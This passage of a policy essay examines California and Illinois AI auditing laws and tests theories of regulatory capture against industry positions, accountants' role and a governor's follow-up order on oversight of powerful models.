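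A bill in Illinois is better evidence of what the companies want. It requires developers of the largest models to pay for an independent audit every year, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. The requirement applies only to firms with annual revenue above $500 million, so it raises costs for the established companies but not for their small competitors, whereas an airline licence protects established companies from new ones. We would expect companies that want assurance about each other to support such a rule. They may also have supported a tolerable rule to avoid a harsher one, as Ball's commenter advised opponents of regulation to do.

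Anthropic has asked for stricter rules than California has imposed. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of powerful models, with government power to block a release, and compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. In its proposal, Anthropic suggested public or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer for money. SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay its own assessor at market rates. The fee can't depend on the result, but a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else the following year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", but these laws still let companies choose and pay their assessors.

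Accountants may be the group that gains most from AB 1405 in Stigler's sense. The law creates a licensed occupation, and certified public accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of its independence and reporting requirements, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This has an innocent explanation, since accountants already follow strict rules about conflicts of interest, but a computer scientist who knows more about AI and less about accounting will face more paperwork. If accounting firms come to dominate AI auditing, that outcome will fit Stigler's theory better than Niskanen's.

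Ball's first assumption, that AI would alarm organised workers, looks right so far. In May 2026 Newsom signed an order on AI and jobs. It tells the state's labour agency to consult unions and employers about how collective bargaining is dealing with AI, according to Weintraub's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order Requiring New Oversight on AI's Impact* (2026). The unions' concerns went to labour officials, but no AI regulator existed, so this can't show whether the unions would have used one.

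Ball's prediction that powers would grow also has some support. On 18 September, nine days after signing the two auditing laws, Newsom issued an order that brought forward several of their deadlines. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verification organisations inside AI companies, independently verifying the companies' risk assessments, and building a government-verified "kill switch" for the most powerful models. But the governor initiated these changes, not an agency looking for more work, and all the proposed tasks concern the dangers Wiener's first bill addressed. Nothing in the order shows the drift Ball expected from those dangers towards protecting teachers and lawyers.
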